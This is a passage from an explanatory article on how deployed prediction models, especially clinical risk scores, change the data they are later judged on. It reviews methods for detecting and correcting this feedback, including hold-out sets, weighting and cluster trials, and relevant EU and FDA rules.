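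If a system uses a **threshold**, researchers can compare cases just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a system that scores students' risk of dropping out. They estimated that placing students in the high-risk category raised their chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Although the data covered more than 200,000 students over nearly a decade, the result is still compatible with no feedback. Schools were free to ignore the scores, and many may have lacked the resources to act on them.

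The threshold method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and it measures the effect only for cases near the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that extending the result to other cases requires also assuming that the effects of the reading and the prediction add together. They advise using such estimates for small changes to a model, because the conclusions become less reliable the more a new model differs from the old one.

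**Logged overrides** record when staff rejected a recommendation. Staff usually have reasons for an override, so comparing these cases with the ones where they followed the recommendation is valid only if the log also contains whatever they noticed. For example, if doctors override alarms for patients they recognise as robust, and the log omits this, treatment looks less effective than it is, as it did when the chart left out frailty.

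*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) identifies assumptions under which some online platforms can estimate their effect on users without making random changes. The method models how users' consumption develops over time. As with the other methods, the data alone can't confirm that the assumptions hold.

### Monitoring a model that alters its own test data

A hospital that already knows its alarms affect treatment may want to find out whether the model has become outdated for other reasons. To do so, it has to remove the effect of feedback from the records. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) consider models that predict a patient's risk if no extra treatment is given, and check them only against patients who received none.

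This check can mislead if the hospital looks at the overall rate among untreated patients. Suppose that each month 100 patients have a 40% risk of hypotension and another 100 have a 5% risk. At first, doctors leave 80 patients in each group untreated, and 22.5% of these 160 patients develop hypotension. After the hospital installs the model, doctors leave only 10 of the high-risk patients untreated but 95 of the low-risk ones, and the rate among untreated patients drops to 8.3% even though nobody's risk has changed.

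Feng and colleagues therefore compare predictions with outcomes within each level of predicted risk, where the untreated rates are still 40% and 5%. They prove that feedback can then be ignored if doctors' choices depend only on the score and other factors included in the analysis, or if doctors also use unrecorded information but the resulting bias stays constant over time. Their method, a CUSUM chart, adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit.

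Heavy reliance on the model still slows detection. If the true untreated risk of the high-risk group fell from 40% to 30%, a simple test would need about 180 untreated patients to detect the drop. Collecting that many would take just over two months if 80 patients went untreated each month, but a year and a half if only 10 did. In simulations where clinicians trusted the model strongly, a competing chart that weighted patients by their chance of treatment never raised an alarm, because clinicians treated almost all high-risk patients.

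Feng and colleagues also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The possible causes included a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus on patients' health. The hospital would still have had to investigate to find the cause.

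A companion paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), examines which measure of performance to watch. The researchers simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange early follow-up appointments. They compared a naive chart with charts that accounted for treatment, using data from treatment that doctors chose freely or treatment assigned at random.

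The naive chart reacted fastest when risks changed for all patients, but mainly because the doctors' response to the model had already made its performance look worse. In other settings it was among the slowest. The most powerful approach was to check whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. Randomising treatment helped only when the change in risk affected patients who got the less common treatment. For this model, Feng and colleagues suggest checking for extreme predictions without randomisation, which relies on the records containing all the important information doctors have.

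### When one recommendation affects another case

Most of these methods assume that a recommendation affects only the case it concerns. If it also affects other cases (a *spillover*), even a perfectly randomised comparison can be wrong.

Suppose 100 patients have the risky reading, but the nurses have time to treat only 50. Without alarms, they choose 50 at random, and 25 of the 100 patients develop hypotension. In a trial, the software issues alarms for a random 50, and the nurses treat exactly those. Five of the 50 patients with alarms develop hypotension, compared with 20 of the 50 without, so the alarm appears to lower the risk by 30 percentage points. But the total is still 25, because the alarms changed only which patients the nurses treated, not how many.

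Randomising whole wards would give the right answer, because wards with and without alarms would have the same rate. But patients on the same ward have much in common, so each adds less information. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of school warning systems that randomised 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, it found a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on the other outcomes measured. If results within a school had a correlation of 0.05, those students would provide about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

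Randomising whole wards also fails if the wards share staff or patients. A city's roads are even harder to divide, because drivers without an app share them with drivers who follow one.

### Where altering a warning would do harm

In the plant, the smallest reliable trial withholds warnings for 20 machines, and about eight more of them fail than if staff had repaired them. The equivalent trial of the hypotension alarm withholds it from 167 patients, about 20 of whom develop hypotension that an alarm would have prevented. CheckerBoard detection requires deliberately wrong predictions, so Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that some settings would need another method. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

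A hospital can reduce the harm by withholding fewer alarms. If it withheld one in ten instead of half, it would need to withhold only about 110, but the trial would require about 1,100 patients instead of 334. It could also randomize alarms only for patients near the threshold, for whom the decision is close anyway, but the result would then apply only to them. Feng and colleagues mention another option, an *encouragement design*, in which the hospital issues every alarm but sends a random half of the doctors an extra reminder to consider it. The reminder then serves as the instrument.

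Gower-Winter and Krempl go further, suggesting that where feedback may be subtle and experiments would be unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect the feedback. Applied strictly, this would also exclude warnings that earlier trials have shown to be beneficial. Withholding warnings is much harder to justify once a hospital has good evidence that they help, so the best time to measure feedback is when the model is first introduced. The surgical trial could keep the device covered for half of its patients because nobody yet knew whether the warnings helped.

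## Evaluating and updating a model whose advice is followed

A hospital that knows its model's advice changes what happens to patients still has to decide what the model should predict, how to refit it and how to find out whether it helps. Ordinary maintenance does little to help with these decisions. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend software that monitors a model's accuracy and triggers an update when it falls. They list changes in patients, clinical practice and record-keeping as causes of falling accuracy, but not the model's own advice. In the plant with 1,000 machines, such software would detect the apparent false alarms in the second year and refit the model, which would then stop raising the alarm.

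### Three risks for one patient

Before the hospital in the hypotension example had a model, doctors gave the drug to 20% of patients with the risky blood pressure reading. Suppose that giving fluid alone, which they have not been doing, would lower the risk to 25%.

| What the model predicts | This patient's risk | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody acts | 40% | How much danger is the patient in without treatment? |
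| Risk under usual care | 34% | How likely is hypotension if doctors carry on as they did before the model? |
| Risk under each possible action | 40% with nothing, 25% with fluid, 10% with the drug | Which treatment would help most? |

A hospital can use the usual-care figure to find where ordinary practice falls short. Using it to decide who can go without treatment is dangerous, as the pneumonia model's low scores for asthmatics showed.

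Usual care also changes once the model is running. The 13% rate with the alarm on is the right figure for a manager estimating next month's cases, but not for deciding when to set off an alarm.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, examine what an alarm should predict when staff act only if it sounds. In that case, the untreated risk is the same as the risk under usual care. If the hospital also knows the risk that remains after staff act, the alarm can sound whenever the untreated risk is higher than that remaining risk. They prove that this alarm prevents as many bad outcomes as any alarm could while prompting the fewest interventions. When there are several treatments to choose from, the untreated risk is not enough, and the model has to predict the result of each treatment.

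### Predicting the result of an action

*Prediction under intervention* estimates a person's risk under a specified treatment strategy. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, write it as

*Rₐ*(τ | *x*) = Pr(*Tₐ* ≤ τ | *X* = *x*).

Here *a* is a strategy such as "never treat" or "start now and continue", *Tₐ* is the time the event would happen under that strategy, τ is the end of the period of interest, and *x* stands for the patient's characteristics.

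A randomised trial is the simplest way to estimate this. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that an analyst can fit one prediction model to the treated arm and another to the control arm. But trials are often small and short, with strict rules on who may take part, so most developers have to use routine records, in which doctors chose the treatment.

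*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for that choice. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the risky reading, half frail and half robust, and this time the records include frailty. Doctors treated 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones. As before, the risk without treatment is 60% for the frail and 20% for the robust, or 40% on average. The table covers the untreated patients.

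| Group | Untreated patients | Cases of hypotension | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 20 | 12 | 5 | 100 | 60 |
| Robust | 80 | 16 | 1.25 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | | 200 | 80 |

A plain count of the untreated patients gives a risk of 28%, which is too low because most of them are robust. Only one frail patient in five went untreated, so each is counted five times to represent the four whom doctors treated as well. The weighted risk is 80/200, or 40%, which is correct. The same weighting corrects the treated patients' risk from 13% to 10%. The drug's estimated benefit therefore doubles, from 15 percentage points to 30.

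The method fails if the records omit frailty. The analyst then sees only that half of all patients went untreated, gives each of them a weight of 2, and arrives back at 28%. It also fails if the records omit actions. If the chart lacked a random half of the treatments, many treated patients would pass for untreated ones, and the weighted estimate would be 24%. Keogh and Van Geloven list the conditions formally:

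- *Exchangeability* means that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.
- *Consistency* means that the treatment in the records is the one the prediction refers to.
- *Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of following the strategy.

The analyst also needs a correct model of how doctors choose treatment, since the weights come from it.

For strategies that last several visits, the analyst also ends each patient's record when treatment departs from the strategy, and weights the remaining data by the inverse of the probability of having followed the strategy that long. If the strategy is to withhold treatment, a patient with an 80% chance of remaining untreated at each of three visits has a weight of 1/0.8³, or about 2. With a 20% chance at each visit, the weight is 125, and the estimate may depend on a few unusual patients. These extreme weights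 are more common when staff follow the model's advice closely.

Keogh and Van Geloven focus mainly on how to check such predictions. Comparing the "no treatment" forecasts with the outcomes of untreated patients can mislead. In the example, a model that correctly forecast 40% would seem to overestimate the risk, because only 28% of the untreated patients developed hypotension. Applying the weights to the check as well removes the discrepancy. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies on prediction under intervention, none of which had assessed how well its predictions performed.

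Some developers combine two separate estimates. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease in New Zealand primary care, multiplies the untreated risk by an average treatment effect obtained through weighting. This approach needs less data than a full model of every action, but the starting figure must be the untreated risk. In the hypotension example, the drug cuts the risk to a quarter, from 40% to 10%. Starting from the usual-care figure of 34% would understate the untreated risk by 6 points and give a treated risk of 8.5%.

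Recorded actions can also help a hospital recover its old baseline. Boeken and colleagues show that data collected while a model is in use aren't enough on their own to estimate what would happen without it. Their method also needs the variables through which the model affects the outcome to be measured both before and after the model is introduced. If treatment is the only such variable, the hospital can combine the risks with and without treatment from its current records (10% and 40%) with the share of patients treated from its old ones (20%), which again gives a baseline of 34%. Subtracting that from the current 13% gives the *deployment effect*, a fall of 21 percentage points. The calculation goes wrong if the alarm also changed which patients doctors treat in ways the records don't show, or if a new guideline has since changed what doctors would do without the model.

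### Patients without a score

With a hold-out set, developers don't need to record actions. The hospital picks some patients at random and issues no score for them. Their doctors can still use any of the usual treatments, and developers fit the next model only to these patients' records. Liley and colleagues suggested this as one remedy for naive updating, and *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) develops it in detail.

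In the hypotension example, the held-out patients would have a rate of 34%, the usual-care risk. If a new guideline led doctors to treat half of such patients even without an alarm, the rate would fall to 25%, and the next model would correctly use that figure. A hold-out set therefore reflects exogenous changes, such as the guideline, without the endogenous changes caused by the model's own alarms. It does not give the untreated risk of 40%, because doctors still treat some held-out patients.

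The disadvantage is that held-out patients do without advice that might have helped them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost of holding out *n* people from a population of *N* as

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost per person with a score fitted to *n* held-out people. As *n* grows, *k*₂ falls, but by less with each added person. Holding out one more person is worthwhile as long as the small improvements for everyone else add up to more than that person loses.

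Suppose 10,000 patients have the risky reading, and each case of hypotension counts as a loss of 1, so *k*₁ is 0.34. Let *k*₂(*n*) be 0.13 + 21/*n*, so a score fitted to 100 patients is no better than having no score.

| Patients held out | Cases among them | Rate with the resulting score | Cases among everyone else | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 34.0% | 3,366 | 3,400 |
| 500 | 170 | 17.2% | 1,634 | 1,804 |
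| 1,000 | 340 | 15.1% | 1,359 | 1,699 |
| 1,500 | 510 | 14.4% | 1,224 | 1,734 |
| 4,000 | 1,360 | 13.5% | 812 | 2,172 |

The best size for the holdout set is 1,000 patients. Those patients have 340 cases instead of the 151 they would have had with the new score. Holding out 500 too few patients leads to 105 more cases overall than the best size, while holding out 500 too many leads to 35 more, which illustrates Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' advice to err on the large side.

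With this kind of learning curve, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A health service with a million such patients would hold out 10,000 of them, or 1%, while a hospital with 1,000 would hold out 316, or nearly a third. The method therefore suits national scores better than local ones.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their approach to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that refits the score every five years, so *N* is 400,000. Two estimation methods put the best hold-out set at 10,271 and 13,313 women, with almost the same expected number of cases, about 8,170 over five years. These sizes are illustrative. The learning curve came from synthetic data, and the paper states that aspirin cuts the risk to 63% of its former level,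 but its cost formula multiplies the risk by 0.37. The paper also gives two values for the rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. With these rates, the 10,271 held-out women would have roughly 17 or 32 more cases, respectively, than if they had received the new score.

The paper's main theorem shows that refitting naively, or never refitting, leads to an excess cost at least proportional to the population size *N*. With a hold-out set of the right size and sufficiently frequent updates, the excess cost grows only as *N*^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger has 100 times the excess cost. The proof assumes that the true risk keeps drifting and that a more accurate score always leads to better outcomes. The second assumption is doubtful, because a hold-out set can keep a score accurate without making it useful. In the tumour example, the model accurately predicted survival under the old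 policy, but patients died because the hospital followed it.

### Why scored but untreated patients are no substitute

Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a hold-out set for refitting the model, even though their data are already available and no treatment altered their outcomes. If doctors had not seen a score, they would have treated some of these patients, so the group doesn't represent usual care. It also doesn't represent the risk without treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

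Suppose that, with the alarm on, doctors treat every frail patient and 80% of the robust ones. The 10% of patients who remain untreated are all robust, and 20% of them develop hypotension. A model fitted to these untreated patients would badly underestimate both the usual-care risk of 34% and the untreated risk of 40%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that recording every prescription would not solve this if doctors also use information missing from the data, because a score changes how much weight doctors give that information and therefore which patients go untreated. They accept a "natural" hold-out set, such as the patients of doctors who choose not to use the score, if those patients and doctors are typical. Doctors who use the score probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so a hospital would need evidence that the hold-out group is typical.

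When patients are held out at random, doctors who have seen hundreds of scores may learn which patients tend to get high ones and start treating similar patients who have no score. The hold-out set then no longer shows what care would be like without the model. Holding out whole wards or practices reduces this problem, as long as their doctors do not also use the score elsewhere.

### Whether it is fair to withhold a score

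*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that patients as a whole are better off if a useful score is withheld for some of them, who form a hold-out set. The paper accepts that doing this without consent may break the duty to give each patient the best care available. But without a hold-out set, successive updates make the score less accurate for everyone, and it may underestimate the risk of the patients in most danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out set confines the harm to its members, while a naive update spreads it over the whole population.

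Chislett and colleagues add that held-out patients lose no treatment options and keep their doctor's judgement. This reply is convincing when doctors do well without the score, but weak when the score detects dangers that doctors miss. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as suitable cases. They concede that the hospital must use a worse score for everybody where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

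Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the next model would fit the rest less well. Consent also does not justify serious harm. Chislett and colleagues worry too that members of a group with few volunteers might feel obliged to join so that the next model works for people like them.

Withholding the model from whole hospitals or districts lets every doctor use all the information available locally, but makes access to the model depend on where patients live. If the selected districts are unusually poor or unhealthy, the updated model will also suit other districts less well. Simple random selection gives the most representative data and spreads the burden most evenly, but patients have no say in it. In Britain, doctors do not need a patient's consent to use a prediction model. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding one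 may require consent, because the hospital does it for other people's benefit.

### How Scotland updated a score that doctors could already see

SPARRA, short for Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission, predicts whether a person will need emergency hospital care in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates scores every month for almost the entire population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Version 3 went into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted version 4 to records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

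Throughout those years, doctors could see version 3's risk estimates and act on them, and Scotland had no hold-out set. If version 3 had estimated a group's risk at 40% and the resulting follow-up had cut it to 25%, version 4 would have learned the lower figure.

In principle, doctors could act on the version 3 score, then look at the version 4 score and act again. That would reproduce the conditions under which version 4 was trained, but Liley, Bohner and colleagues considered it impractical. They proposed giving doctors a single number, the higher of the two scores. The patients in the example would keep their 40% score. On the historical data, ranking and calibration were slightly worse with this rule than with version 4 alone.

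The rule is a simple safeguard against the most dangerous error, but it never lets the displayed risk fall. If the risk had fallen to 25% because of a better drug and not because of the score, doctors would still see 40%. This problem would grow with each new version, because adding another score to the maximum can raise it but never lower it.

The published comparison cannot show how much the safeguard matters. Where the two versions differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated, but the test data came from the same years, when doctors were using version 3. The result therefore does not show that version 4 would stay well calibrated once doctors stopped using version 3. The developers also did not measure how often doctors had acted on the old score, so the bias could be anything from negligible to serious. The gain from updating is clearer. Of the 50,000 people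 each version ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more later had an emergency admission or died in version 4's group than in version 3's.

### Testing whether the advice helps

A model can be accurate and have clean data and still not help patients. Accuracy after deployment doesn't show whether a model helps. At the plant, the model's AUC fell while repairs were preventing failures, and at the cancer hospital, the model's AUC rose while more patients died.

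Balcarcel and colleagues recommend *cluster-randomised trials*, in which researchers randomly choose which wards, hospitals or teams use the model, then compare patients' outcomes. Such a trial would compare 28 failures per 1,000 machines with 68 for the plant's alarm, and 100 survivors per 200 patients with 120 for the cancer hospital's model. These comparisons don't use the model's forecasts, so they don't depend on whether the forecasts came true. The trial also tests the model together with the staff's response to it, which is what a hospital adopts.

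The number of wards a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose each ward contributes 100 patients and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.05. To detect a fall in hypotension from 34% to 13% with the usual 80% power, a trial would need about four wards with the alarm and four without. With so few wards, one unusual ward could distort the result. To detect a fall from 34% to 31%, the trial would need about 230 wards in each group.

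Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of trials. Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed and the model may need refitting. A result from one group of hospitals may not hold in others, where staff respond differently. A trial also tests only one version of a model, and developers may release several before the trial ends.

A permanent hold-out set could partly fill this gap. Chislett and colleagues note that a randomly chosen set also lets a hospital measure the score's effect. In the example with 1,000 held-out patients, the hospital would see a rate of 34% among them and about 15% among the rest. It could repeat the comparison after every update. If it held out whole wards, it would in effect be running a small, continuous cluster trial.

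### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

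This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone its main obligations for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

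Even then, the provision will not address much of the problem. It covers only systems that continue to learn, but a model that never changes still alters its own later readings whenever staff act on its advice. A factory that replaces its model once a year with a refitted one could also argue that neither version learns while in use. The provision's reference to biased outputs fits a patrol map that sends officers back to the same streets, but not the plant's first model, which was unbiased and still made the later records misleading. Article 15 also does not specify whether a model should predict the untreated risk, the usual-care risk or the risk under each action, and developers cannot remove a bias without deciding which is correct.

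Some advisory systems may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. A system often counts as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of something else. The 2026 amendments clarify that AI which only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a safety component, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI models that qualify as medical devices. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, which manufacturers can submit along with their devices. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to the model, how it will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

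A plan of this kind requires a manufacturer to think about retraining in advance, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also urge. But those headings do not specify which risk the retrained model should predict, or whether its training data should come from patients the earlier version had helped. A manufacturer could retrain on such patients, test the new version on more patients like them, and find excellent calibration. The plant's second model would have passed that test just before the plant withdrew the repairs. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly warned that an earlier FDA proposal could let biases from updating go undetected.

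Evidence collected after approval could expose the problem, but it has been scarce. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 review of medical AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020, which found that hardly any had been evaluated after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, does not require authors to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

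British rules may make the feedback harder to correct. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues report that the United Kingdom regulates a score as a medical device if it prescribes a particular action, so developers there offer many scores for information only. Doctors then decide for themselves how to respond, and the records rarely show which decisions the score influenced.
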